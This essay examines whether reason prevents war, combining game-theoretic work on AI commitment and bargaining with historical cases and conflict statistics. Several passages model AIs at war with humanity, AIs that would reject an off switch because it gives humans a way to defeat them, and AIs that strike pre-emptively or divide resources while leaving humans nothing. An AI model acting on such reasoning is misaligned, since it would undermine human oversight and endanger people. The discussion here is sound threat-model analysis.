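The *prisoner's dilemma* shows why promises matter. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to disarm or rearm, without knowing the other's choice. If both disarm, each gets 3 points, and if both rearm, each gets 1. If only one rearms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by rearming, so both rearm and get 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both disarmed.

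Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how computer programs could avoid mutual rearmament. Each player sends a program to decide on its behalf, and the programs can read each other's code. Suppose both countries send a program that disarms if the other program is identical to it and rearms otherwise. The programs match, so both disarm and each country gets 3. A country that sent any other program would face an opponent that rearms, and would get at most 1. Neither country can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once and no court enforces the result. Tennenholtz calls such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium.

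The same method could have prevented the war between A and B. If B could have sent a program that was certain to leave A 0.7 of the territory in both periods, A would have expected 1.4 from peace and only 1.3 from war.

Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space in either program's code would lead both to rearm. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduced a more flexible program. With a small probability, it disarms without checking its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. Two such programs always disarm, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that disarms without checking, and every earlier step copies that choice. If the probability is 0.1, an opponent that always rearms will average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, far less than the 3 it would get if both disarmed.

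Other programs disarm only if they can prove that the opponent will disarm. Earlier researchers showed that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to programs that know only part of their opponent's code or have only a rough idea of it. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation stable and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. Rivals might therefore gain something from a partial view of each other.

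Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time even with revealing names removed from the code. Later models are much better programmers. But these strategies were written as readable instructions, whereas an advanced AI consists largely of numbers learned in training. To trust one, a rival would have to predict how those numbers will make it behave in situations nobody has tested.

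### Revealing secrets safely

If agents can prove how strong they are, they may stop keeping it secret, even without a treaty. The strongest will reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give way. The next strongest will do the same so that nobody mistakes their silence for weakness, and so will each weaker agent in turn. Clifton notes that this argument often fails, partly because proving strength can also reveal other information.

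*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two sites is Country 2's weak point. Suppose Country 1 would gain 0.1 by a sneak attack on the right site and lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong one. It would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it holds back. After an inspection, it would know the right site and attack. A strong Country 2 may therefore refuse to admit the inspectors. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it will then demand too much, and they will go to war.

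Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, *conditional disclosure*, Country 2 reveals its secrets only if Country 1 has already bound itself to an agreed settlement and to not exploiting what it learns. AIs might do this by placing copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's code, check the commitments and report only the agreed actions and the information each side had consented to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

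DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with these abilities and a common prior can always reach a stable outcome that wastes nothing. The result covers private information as well as broken promises. But they describe it as an ideal standard, and say that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet it. An AI would also have to prove that the code it displayed was the code that controlled its actions. Otherwise, a rival could show inspectors a peaceful program while a different one controlled its missiles.

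The order in which AIs acquire abilities could therefore matter more than how intelligent they eventually become. Clifton points out that early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect each other or design a trustworthy successor. They might also know how to become more transparent but be afraid to spend time on it while a rival gained strength. Even very advanced AIs might be too complicated for anyone to check without enormous computing power.

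### Merging goals

In a *value handshake*, two AIs with different goals make a deal that favours each in proportion to its power, instead of fighting. *Values handshakes* (2021) quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and aliens build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two AIs fought, either could be destroyed, both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and even the winner might be badly weakened.

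According to *What is a "value handshake"?*, the AIs could divide the universe based on their chances of victory, or merge into one AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals. A merger would solve the commitment problem because no separate party would remain to break the deal.

The AIs would need to choose the merged goal carefully. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If the merged AI scored 0.6 points for each tonne of paperclips and 0.4 for each tonne of thumbtacks, it would make only paperclips, because each tonne of metal would score more as paperclips. The thumbtack AI would then be better off fighting. The treaty would have to fix a 60:40 split directly, or use a lottery to choose which goal the merged AI would pursue.

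In a handshake, each side would also gain according to its power rather than its need. Two AIs that didn't care about people could stay at peace with each other and leave humanity with nothing.

### Too many possible deals

The methods that make peace possible usually allow many different peace deals. Tennenholtz proved that matching programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against opponents determined to punish it. In the disarmament game, the programs could have Country 1 toss a coin to decide whether to rearm while Country 2 always disarms. Country 1 would average 4 and Country 2 would average 1.5. Country 2 would accept this if the only alternative were 1, but it would prefer an equal deal or one in its own favour. If each country sent a program for the deal it preferred, the programs would not match and both would rearm.

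Opponents who both want to be fair may still fight, because there are several reasonable standards of fairness. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. The first treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

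The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose that war is worth nothing to either AI, that neither can gain more than 100, and that the second loses half a point for each point the first gains. The Nash solution gives the first AI 100 and the second 50, since 100 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If the first AI has bound itself to accept no less than 100 and the second has bound itself to concede no more than 67, they will fight, and each will believe that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

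Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may have reason to bind themselves before learning more, because waiting can let an opponent commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first will win, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Each therefore wants to commit early, even though both would benefit from more time to think. Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*.

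Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. Without seeing the other's choice, each can either lock in a demand for 70 or wait. If only one locks in, the other accepts the remaining 30. If both wait, they get 50 each, and if both lock in, they fight and get nothing. Locking in is better if the other AI is less than 40 per cent likely to do so. If the AIs are alike and neither can predict the other, the only stable result is for each to lock in with a probability of 0.4. They will then fight 16 per cent of the time and average 42 each, compared with the 50 each they would get if neither could lock in.

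The ability to make reliable promises can cause wars as well as prevent them. Clifton adds that even if perfect credibility would be safe, modest improvements in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging agents to make more threats.

One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that an AI might have to commit before it became wiser, though he is not certain the problem is serious. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligence would avoid the problem. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though he still thought his proposal might stop small clashes between demands from becoming disasters. So nobody has yet shown that intelligence alone would solve the problem.

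Researchers have recently looked for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, an AI could adopt a surrogate goal, so that it would take a threat to do something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, as seriously as a threat to what it really valued. An opponent could then make the harmless threat, and if their demands were incompatible, the opponent would simulate clouds instead of destroying a city.

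Safe Pareto improvements do not require the two sides to agree on what is fair. But *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) finds that in some settings it is computationally hard to tell whether any exist. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) warns that AIs or the people overseeing them might make early commitments that rule such improvements out.

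### Agents that want to do harm

All these methods rely on both sides wanting to avoid the losses of war. An agent that values its opponent's losses has less reason to settle. In the basic bargaining example, A expected 0.5 from a war and B expected 0.25, so A would accept any share of the territory above 0.5. If A cared only about how far ahead of B it was, war would give it an average lead of 0.25, so it would hold out for at least 0.625 of the territory. If A wanted only to leave B with as little as possible, it would insist on 0.75, at which point B would be just as willing to fight as to settle.

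Clifton thinks purely spiteful agents are unlikely, but even mild spite makes it easier for a mistake to cause conflict when the two sides also have secrets. Developers could create spite by accident if they reward AIs for beating opponents, because an AI can then improve its rank by harming the others, even if it also harms itself somewhat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that has produced much of this research, now also studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. More intelligence would not remove these motives, for the reasons behind the orthogonality thesis.

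### War between AIs and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AIs and humans. He considers AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours (partly because of instrumental convergence), and have roughly as much power as humanity, since much weaker AIs would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain with us.

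Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would both find it hard to estimate their chances of winning a war against each other. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of victory, and there have been no such wars to learn from. The two sides might fight over computer networks instead of land, and biological weapons might not harm machines. Even developers have little insight into how their AI systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

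He recognises that this would not matter if both sides were unsure in the same way. But AIs and humans may weigh the same evidence differently, and many people may assume that AIs can never be more than docile servants. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources at stake. Humans think they have a 0.9 chance of winning, while the AIs think humans have a 0.4 chance. Humans then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, and the AIs expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These claims add up to 1.2, which is more than the total of 1, so no division will satisfy both. If the two sides agreed on any odds, their claims would add up to only 0.8.

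The balance of power might also change quickly. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, their abilities sometimes jump unexpectedly, and they increasingly help to build better AIs. Humans might attack while they still could, or the AIs might expect this and strike first. Goldstein points to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The obvious compromises would shift power too. An AI that accepted an off switch would give humans a way to defeat it, and humans who let AIs improve themselves would soon face a stronger opponent.

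If war began, it might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Human enemies often limit wars by not crossing lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. Each also has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

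Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes:

- **Disagreement about strength:** measure AI abilities better, study how the systems work, run war games, and design AIs that weigh evidence as humans do.
- **Shifts in power:** limit how fast AI abilities grow, and prevent AIs from improving other AIs.
- **Total war:** separate civilian AIs from military ones, and perhaps give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.
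- **Too little to lose:** give AIs property rights so that they can trade with people, and a place in democratic institutions.

The argument about shifts in power is the most worrying, because it would apply even if both sides had perfect information. The argument about disagreement depends partly on human overconfidence, which better evidence could correct. Some of the remedies conflict. Goldstein suggests that AIs with many different designs would find it harder to unite against humanity, but AIs with very different designs could not all reason like humans. Territory and legal rights might give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but would also give them more power if they decided to break it.

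Goldstein also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it would side with a human state rather than with other AIs. That might prevent a war between AIs and humanity, but it could make wars between states more dangerous.

### AIs that serve rival states

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* asks how a country would react if a rival were about to build an AI that had general human abilities and was fully under the rival's control. Even an AI controlled this well could cause the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to preventive war. The threatened country might attack the project before it was finished, especially if it expected to have no chance afterwards.

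Once both states had such AIs, they could use them to help find settlements that human negotiators had missed and check whether each side was keeping a treaty. This is the most plausible part of Gawdat's story about two AIs that settle a war in a microsecond. But the governments would still have to accept the settlement, and a leader who expected to gain from war could reject it. Governments would also hesitate to show the code of their military AIs to a rival, who might find weaknesses in it, as the inspectors would in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example.

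A government that can overrule its AI can also break any promise the AI makes. To make the promise fully reliable, the government would have to give up that power, and then nobody could call off a threat the AI made by mistake. Governments could hand over more limited powers. For example, a program that both sides had inspected could release payments under a treaty, while each government kept command of its own forces. The payments would then be reliable, but either government could still order an attack.

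## The historical record: forecasts, individuals and long-run trends

Formal models show that rational opponents can fight, but they don't show how often clear thinking has prevented war. Some historical evidence bears on that question. Before 1914, two widely read authors argued that a great European war would be ruinous, but their warnings achieved little. Several of the twentieth century's most brilliant people recorded their opinions about particular wars. Intelligence test scores also rose for most of that century, so researchers can ask whether war became rarer over the same period.

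### Bloch's war of trenches and famine

Jan Bloch, a banker from Warsaw, spent eight years studying how new weapons would change war. In a six-volume work, whose conclusions appeared in English in 1899, he argued that war between the great powers had become impossible, in the sense that any government that started one would destroy itself. He made an exception for smaller wars such as colonial campaigns.

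Bloch's argument began with the magazine rifle, which fired several bullets without reloading. By his figures, a soldier could shoot twelve times as fast as in 1870 and kill at a mile or more, and smokeless powder no longer gave away his position. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while the attackers crossed 300 yards of open ground. He therefore expected both armies to dig in, with neither able to reach the other. Governments would have to feed millions of soldiers while trade and industry broke down. He predicted that the war would end in famine and "the bankruptcy of nations and the break-up of the whole social organisation".

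Eurozine's *Overcoming war* calls Bloch the intellectual father of the international peace conference held at The Hague in 1899. Fifteen years later, the First World War proved him right about the fighting. The armies on the Western Front dug in within a few months, and most attempts to break through gained little ground, with enormous losses. Hunger spread in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and four empires collapsed. But Bloch had expected generals to stop attacking after one or two slaughters, and they went on attacking for four years. He also underestimated how long governments could keep fighting by borrowing, raising taxes, rationing food and taking control of industry.

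Many officers had known the danger of modern firepower. In *Men against Fire* (1984), the British historian Michael Howard described how they studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, in which Japanese infantry captured well-defended Russian trenches. They concluded that soldiers with high morale could still win if their commanders accepted terrible losses. They used the evidence about firepower to judge how heavy those losses would be, and many thought victory was worth them.

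### Angell's argument that conquest does not pay

Bloch's case rested on the cost of fighting. The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1909) that even a victory that cost little would gain the winner nothing. He reasoned that modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, which tie together banks and businesses in different countries. A conqueror that seized the defeated country's property would destroy confidence in those contracts and ruin its own lenders and traders too. If it left property alone, it would still gain nothing, because the same people would own the same farms and factories as before. Angell wrote that Londoners would likewise be no richer if the City of London annexed the county of Hertford.

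He also compared the prices of government bonds. Investors would pay 96 for a Belgian bond that paid 3 a year, but only 82 for a German one. Belgium could therefore borrow at about 3.1 per cent and Germany at about 3.7 per cent, although Germany had a far stronger army. Military power did not seem to make a country's bonds a safer investment.

The argument applies better to citizens than to governments. A government that annexes a province can tax its people, conscript its young men and control the output of its mines, whoever owns them. The American political scientist Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers have extracted a great deal from modern industrial economies, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe. Some conquests profit the conqueror, and a more intelligent ruler might be better at identifying them.

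People often remember Angell as having said that war was impossible shortly before it broke out. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* calls this a common mistake, since he had said that war was irrational. In *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), Angell complained that four out of five casual newspaper references to his book repeated the error. He quoted his own preface, which said that war was not impossible but futile, and a 1913 letter that called war "extremely likely". He had always held that the folly of war deters only people who recognise it. He reasoned that an enemy acts on what he believes to be his interest, and so had opposed any cut in Britain's military budget while its rivals still believed in conquest.

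His reply is correct, and the outbreak of war did not refute him. But his argument could do little for peace by itself. Everyone with the power to start a war would have had to accept it, and even that might not have been enough. German leaders in 1914 were worried about Russia's growing strength, which could have given even a leader who expected no profit from conquest a reason to fight a preventive war.

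Angell did admit one mistake. He had thought that a modern conqueror would not wreck a defeated country's economy, because hurting itself to do so would be a kind of "inverted altruism". In his view, the Allies did this to Germany in the Treaty of Versailles, with confiscations and trade restrictions that damaged their own recovery. If he was right about the damage, the treaty supported his claim that such policies are futile. It also showed that governments will choose them anyway, partly because voters who have just fought a war want the enemy to suffer.

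### Einstein and Freud on reason and aggression

In 1932 the League of Nations invited Einstein to discuss a problem of his choice with anyone he liked. He asked Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, whether anything could free humanity from war. In *Why War?* (Einstein and Freud, 1932), they agreed that the only sure remedy was an international authority with the power to enforce its judgements, and that psychological forces stood in the way.

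Einstein blamed war on politicians who wanted power and businessmen who profited from selling arms. He asked how so few people could persuade so many to risk their lives. Part of his answer was that rulers controlled the schools and the press, but he thought this could work only because people have a "lust for hatred and destruction". He hoped Freud could suggest ways of educating people to resist it. In his experience, though, intellectuals were the most likely to give in to mass hatred, because they learned about life from reading rather than direct experience.

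In October 1914, 93 prominent German scholars and artists signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct of the war, among them the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber. Einstein supported a counter-manifesto, but only three other people signed it. Some of the world's best scientists had endorsed claims about events in Belgium that they had not checked. The episode doesn't prove that intellectuals are worse than other people, since no comparable group of non-intellectuals was asked to sign.

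Freud replied that the ideal would be a community in which everyone subordinated their instincts to reason, but that this hope was "utterly utopian". He thought emotional ties between people offered a better defence against war. He also thought that he and Einstein hated war so much because civilisation had changed their natures. He said they were pacifists because they could not help it, and so they found it easy to think of arguments for pacifism.

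Few psychologists now accept the instinct to destroy on which Freud based much of his letter. His remark about pacifists is more useful. It suggests that clever people who oppose war may have started with a horror of violence and used their intelligence to defend it, rather than reasoned their way to peace, as is usually assumed. Other clever people defend a hatred of the enemy in the same way. Yet Freud also counted the strengthening of the intellect among the main effects of civilisation, and thought that this and a well-founded fear of future wars might eventually end war.

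### Von Neumann and the atomic bomb

The mathematician John von Neumann helped to create game theory, the electronic computer and the atomic bomb, and colleagues thought he was the quickest thinker they had ever met. He also favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. The Guardian Weekly's *Number cruncher* quotes him as saying that war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but when". He said that if someone proposed bombing them tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

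The remark seems to come from an obituary in Life magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), and so to have reached print only after his death, though writers often present it as something he told the magazine in 1950. An essay on the history website Bunk adds that he enjoyed provoking people and may have said it for effect. His general attitude is not in doubt, however. At a Senate hearing in 1955 he described himself as violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most.

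The reasoning behind a preventive attack is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a war in 1950 would have killed 10 million people and that a war ten years later, with many more bombs on both sides, would have killed 100 million. Attacking at once would then have saved lives on average if the chance of the later war was above 10 per cent. Von Neumann apparently put the chance close to 100 per cent. If it was really 5 per cent, attacking would have killed twice as many people on average as waiting.

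The argument therefore depends on a political forecast, and mathematical genius gives little help with that. A review in The New Republic warns against assuming that von Neumann was right about nuclear war because he was right about so much in science. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, which shows that war was not inevitable, though the risk may still have been large.

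### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher and logician Bertrand Russell is a harder case, because he wanted above all to prevent war. American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a notice of a book about von Neumann, places Russell among those who made the same arguments and quotes from a letter he wrote in 1945. The letter does not support this. Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but he called this something he "should not dream of advocating".

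Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces what Russell said between 1945 and 1948. Perkins distinguishes calling for immediate war, which Russell never did, from threatening war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons. He also asks whether Russell expected the threat to work, since someone who issues an ultimatum and expects a refusal is in effect recommending war.

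Until the end of 1947, Russell made the threat in public and usually predicted that it would succeed. In *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945), written days after Hiroshima, he hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose peace on the rest. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation that would press the Soviet Union to join and could rightly go to war if it refused. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a Western alliance should say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought Russia would probably agree, but said that if it did not, the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government.

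Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In a private letter that May, he still supported the threat but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war". Perkins calls this the only time Russell endorsed an ultimatum that he expected to fail. In November, at Westminster School, he said that if Soviet aggression continued, a war before Russia had atomic bombs would be better than a war afterwards or surrender. Newspapers reported that he had called for war, which he denied. Perkins thinks the denial was fair, because Russell was comparing outcomes in reply to a question and had just recommended stronger defences. He later gave inconsistent accounts of his statements, but he told the BBC in 1959 that he did not repent of them and that if you make a threat you must be "prepared to have your bluff called".

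*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) compares Russell with Einstein. Both wanted a world government, both feared a nuclear arms race, and neither opposed every war. Einstein proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, going ahead without it in the hope that it would join later. Russell would have threatened the Soviet Union. He saw Stalin as another Hitler and regretted having supported concessions to Germany in the 1930s, whereas Einstein gave more weight to what the Soviet people had suffered in the war. Each man was able to follow the other's argument, but they disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted and how great a danger would justify fighting.

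Perkins also points out that Russell underrated the possibility that the two sides would coexist. Russell had suggested something like this in 1945, when he described an American-led alliance that would protect its members without a world government. After Stalin's death and the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, he became a leading campaigner for coexistence and disarmament.

### McNamara's lesson from Cuba

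Coexistence nearly failed in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, had taught at Harvard Business School and built his career on statistical analysis. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War* (2003), he said he had learned from the crisis that "rationality will not save us". In his view, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational, but they still came close to destroying their own societies.

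McNamara did not learn how close the Cuban missile crisis had come to nuclear war until 1992, at a conference in Havana. Castro told him that 162 nuclear warheads had been on the island during the crisis, 90 of them for use on the battlefield, and that he had urged Khrushchev to use them if the Americans invaded. American commanders had been preparing to invade without knowing about most of these weapons. McNamara concluded that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

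The Cuban missile crisis could also be seen as a success for reason, since Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba and the United States secretly promised to remove its own from Turkey. But Kennedy was bargaining without private Soviet information that would have made an invasion look far more dangerous. More careful advisers might have warned him how little they knew, though they could not have deduced the number of warheads in Cuba.

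McNamara's record in Vietnam is stronger evidence against the hope that clever leaders avoid futile wars. He and other gifted officials expanded the war while relying on measures of progress, such as counts of enemy dead, that were poor indicators of whether they were winning. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that they had been "terribly wrong".

### Great scientists and Nazi leaders

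A few famous people can illustrate almost any theory, so it would be better to look at whole groups, as Scott Aaronson has done with scientists. As Dung restates his argument, very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, whereas a large part of the German population did. Intelligence may have helped these scientists and intellectuals see what was wrong with Nazism.

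But the Nazis did not leave scientists free to choose. A law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from public posts, and the economist Fabian Waldinger found that about 18 per cent of mathematics professors at German universities lost their jobs. They did not need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. A fair test would compare scientists whom the Nazis left alone with other Germans in the same position. Those scientists have a much less impressive record, and most stayed and kept working. The physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, publicly praised Hitler as early as 1924. Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the party in 1933. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception to Aaronson's rule, although Heisenberg never joined the party and his main service to the regime was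 research on nuclear fission.

Other educated Germans did no better. About 45 per cent of the country's doctors joined the Nazi party, a larger share than in most professions. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

People who argue that intelligence has nothing to do with goodness often cite the tests that Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, gave to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. In *Nuremberg Diary* (1947), he reported IQ scores from 106, for the propagandist Julius Streicher, to 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring scored 138. The average was 128, higher than about 97 per cent of the population. The court acquitted Schacht and two others, but without them the average is still 127.

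This argument has its own selection problem. The defendants were ministers, admirals, generals and senior officials, and people in any country rarely reach such posts unless they are good at planning, argument and paperwork. If every government chose its ministers from the cleverest 5 per cent, the leaders of the best and the worst governments would have similar test scores. To learn whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to become Nazis, Gilbert would have needed scores for ordinary Germans who supported the party and for others who resisted it.

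Even so, the Nuremberg scores show that high intelligence did not prevent these men from planning aggressive wars and mass murder. It probably helped some of them do it. Aaronson's examples don't refute this, and he could accept it while still holding that intelligence makes such conduct less likely.

### The escalator of reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. He includes an "escalator of reason" among the causes, along with stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women and wider sympathy for strangers.

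In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator, because people who begin to reason may have to go further than they intended. He argued that people who live in groups have to defend their conduct to one another. A man who takes more than his share of the food cannot persuade the others by saying that it benefits him. He has to offer a principle that they could also accept, such as that hunters deserve more, and the principle will then apply to other hunters too. Once people reason in this way, they may notice that favouring their own tribe is as arbitrary as favouring themselves.

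Pinker replied to Hume's objection that reason cannot supply goals. He argued that reason leads towards peace if the reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can talk to them. Each then has a reason to propose that nobody attack anybody. This reply is sensible for humans, who nearly always meet both conditions. It gives much less reason to expect peace from an agent so powerful that nobody can harm it, since that agent would gain nothing from the agreement.

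Pinker cited the *Flynn effect*, named after the political scientist James Flynn, as evidence that people have become better reasoners. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Pinker calculated that an average teenager in his own time would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child says that both are mammals. Pinker suggested that the same habit of abstraction helps people see a conflict from the other side, which requires setting aside their own position and thinking about the general case.

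Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, not that earlier generations were stupid. The Flynn effect is therefore weak evidence that intelligence, in the sense of general skill at reaching goals, has risen. However, Singer's argument may depend on just this habit of considering hypothetical cases.

The timing is also a problem for this idea, because scores were already rising in the first half of the century, when the two world wars took place. The Germans who invaded Poland would probably have scored higher than their grandparents. Pinker applies the idea mainly to the decades after 1945, when other things also changed. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, many rich countries became close allies and trading partners, and governments largely stopped recognising conquests. Each of these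 changes could have reduced war even if people's reasoning had not improved.

Pinker also offered a small piece of evidence about leaders. The psychologist Dean Simonton had estimated the IQs of American presidents from their biographies, and Pinker found that among presidents since 1945, each extra IQ point was associated with 13,440 fewer deaths in the wars the country fought. He acknowledged that this mostly reflects three presidents with high estimates, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton, who kept out of very destructive wars. The comparison covers only about a dozen presidents, so one different decision could change the result. Kennedy also took a greater risk of catastrophic war, over Cuba, than most of the others did.

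### Has war really declined?

Pinker's "escalator of reason" is meant to explain a decline in war, so it depends on war having become less common or less deadly. His figures show that battle deaths fell from about 22 per 100,000 people worldwide in 1950 to fewer than 1 in the early 2000s. No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953.

Critics reply that a long quiet period may be due to chance. The largest wars have killed thousands of times as many people as a typical one, so a few rare disasters account for most of the deaths. An average taken over a period without such a disaster will make the world look much safer than it is.

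The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied more than 500 conflicts over two thousand years in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They found that wars killing at least ten million people were more than a century apart on average, and found no sign that the intervals had changed. If such wars start at random about once a century, the chance of going at least 80 years without one is about 45 per cent, so the absence of such a war since 1945 would not be surprising even if the danger had stayed the same.

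In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter as large. There were 19 large wars in the 117 years up to 1939 and only five in the 64 years after that. The drop could be due to chance, because long runs of violence and calm also appeared in his simulations, where the underlying risk of war never changed. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend.

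The American political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to Pinker's use of war deaths per person. If the world's population doubles and its wars stay the same size, that figure falls by half, although governments have become no more peaceful. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he instead examined how often countries that were in a position to fight used force, and how far conflicts escalated. He found that the use of force did not decline during the Cold War but fell after it ended. He found no decline in the tendency of wars to become very deadly.

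Deaths per person are still the right measure of an individual's risk of dying in a war, but Braumoeller's measures are closer to the question here, which is whether decision-makers have become less willing to fight.

Pinker answered Taleb in an essay, *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He wrote that he had never predicted that great wars would not return, and that his book had explained that the sizes of wars vary in this extreme way. He also pointed out that his case covered murder, torture, slavery and cruel punishments, which do not depend on a few rare events. That is a fair defence of the book, but war remains the part of his case with the least secure statistics.

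Pinker's defenders add that failing to find a trend does not prove there is none. If the risk of a war that kills ten million people had halved after 1945, from once a century to once in two centuries, the chance of 80 years without one would have risen from about 45 to 67 per cent. Eighty years without such a war is therefore only weak evidence of a decline. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used more sensitive methods in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) and found that wars between states did become less deadly, most likely from about 1965. War may have declined, but the data cannot settle whether it has, and they are even less able to show that better reasoning was the cause.

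### Conflict since 2023

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the main source of data on armed conflict, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). It had recorded 59 in 2023 and 61 in 2024 (*UCDP*, 2025). Thirteen of the conflicts in 2025 each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the programme's threshold for a war. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. The eight included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, and fighting between India and Pakistan. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia.

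Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including about 76,500 civilians whom governments and armed groups killed deliberately, many of them in Sudan. Russia's war against Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Rustad (2026) finds in *Conflict Trends* that fighting involving states killed more people in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021.

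Counting conflicts can exaggerate the change. Rustad notes that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, because several governments were fighting more than one enemy. Myanmar alone had five conflicts. She puts deaths in conflicts involving states at about 153,000, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide. That is several times the rate of the early 2000s but less than a tenth of the rate in 1950.

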